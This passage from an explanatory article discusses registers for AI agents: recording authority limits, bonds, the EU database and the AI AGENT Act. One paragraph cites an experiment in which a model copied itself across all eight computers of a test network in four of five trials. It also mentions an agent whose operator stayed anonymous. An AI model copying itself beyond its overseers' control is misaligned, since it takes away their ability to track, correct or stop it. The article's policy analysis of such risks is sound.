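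The register would also record the limits of each agent's authority before it acted. Someone who had recorded a $5,000 total limit could not easily claim later that it was unclear. Blycha and colleagues want registration to begin when an agent is created, because a later entry would not show who had authorised its earlier acts. If each of the orchestrator's sub-agents needed an entry, the register could link those short-lived agents to the shop even after they stopped running.

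Other registration schemes have been proposed or exist in a limited form. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. At the highest level, the agent's deployer would post a bond, money set aside for possible claims. The bond could help the wholesaler if the outside company were insolvent. The EU requires providers to register many high-risk AI systems, but its database does not control what the systems do. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers of consumer agents to register with the FTC before their agents could use the major online platforms it covers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill does not specify when an agent binds its user or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide losses from unauthorised acts.

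A register works only if enough businesses refuse unregistered agents. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have stayed anonymous unless GitHub or the companies supplying the AI models had required registration. Agents that copy themselves would be a harder problem. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a test network in four of five trials, after the researchers made breaking in trivially easy. A register would not stop such copying, but the copies could find it harder to buy computing power or sell their work.

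The register would also have to stay accurate. If the shop had registered Dana as the responsible person and not updated the entry after Dana left, the wholesaler would find a former employee's name. Registering the shop instead would avoid this, but would not establish that the shop was at fault. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how a recorded limit should affect claims by outsiders. The shop could cite its $5,000 limit to show that it had been careful, while the wholesaler could cite the same entry to show that the shop had foreseen overspending and relied on a limit that did not work.
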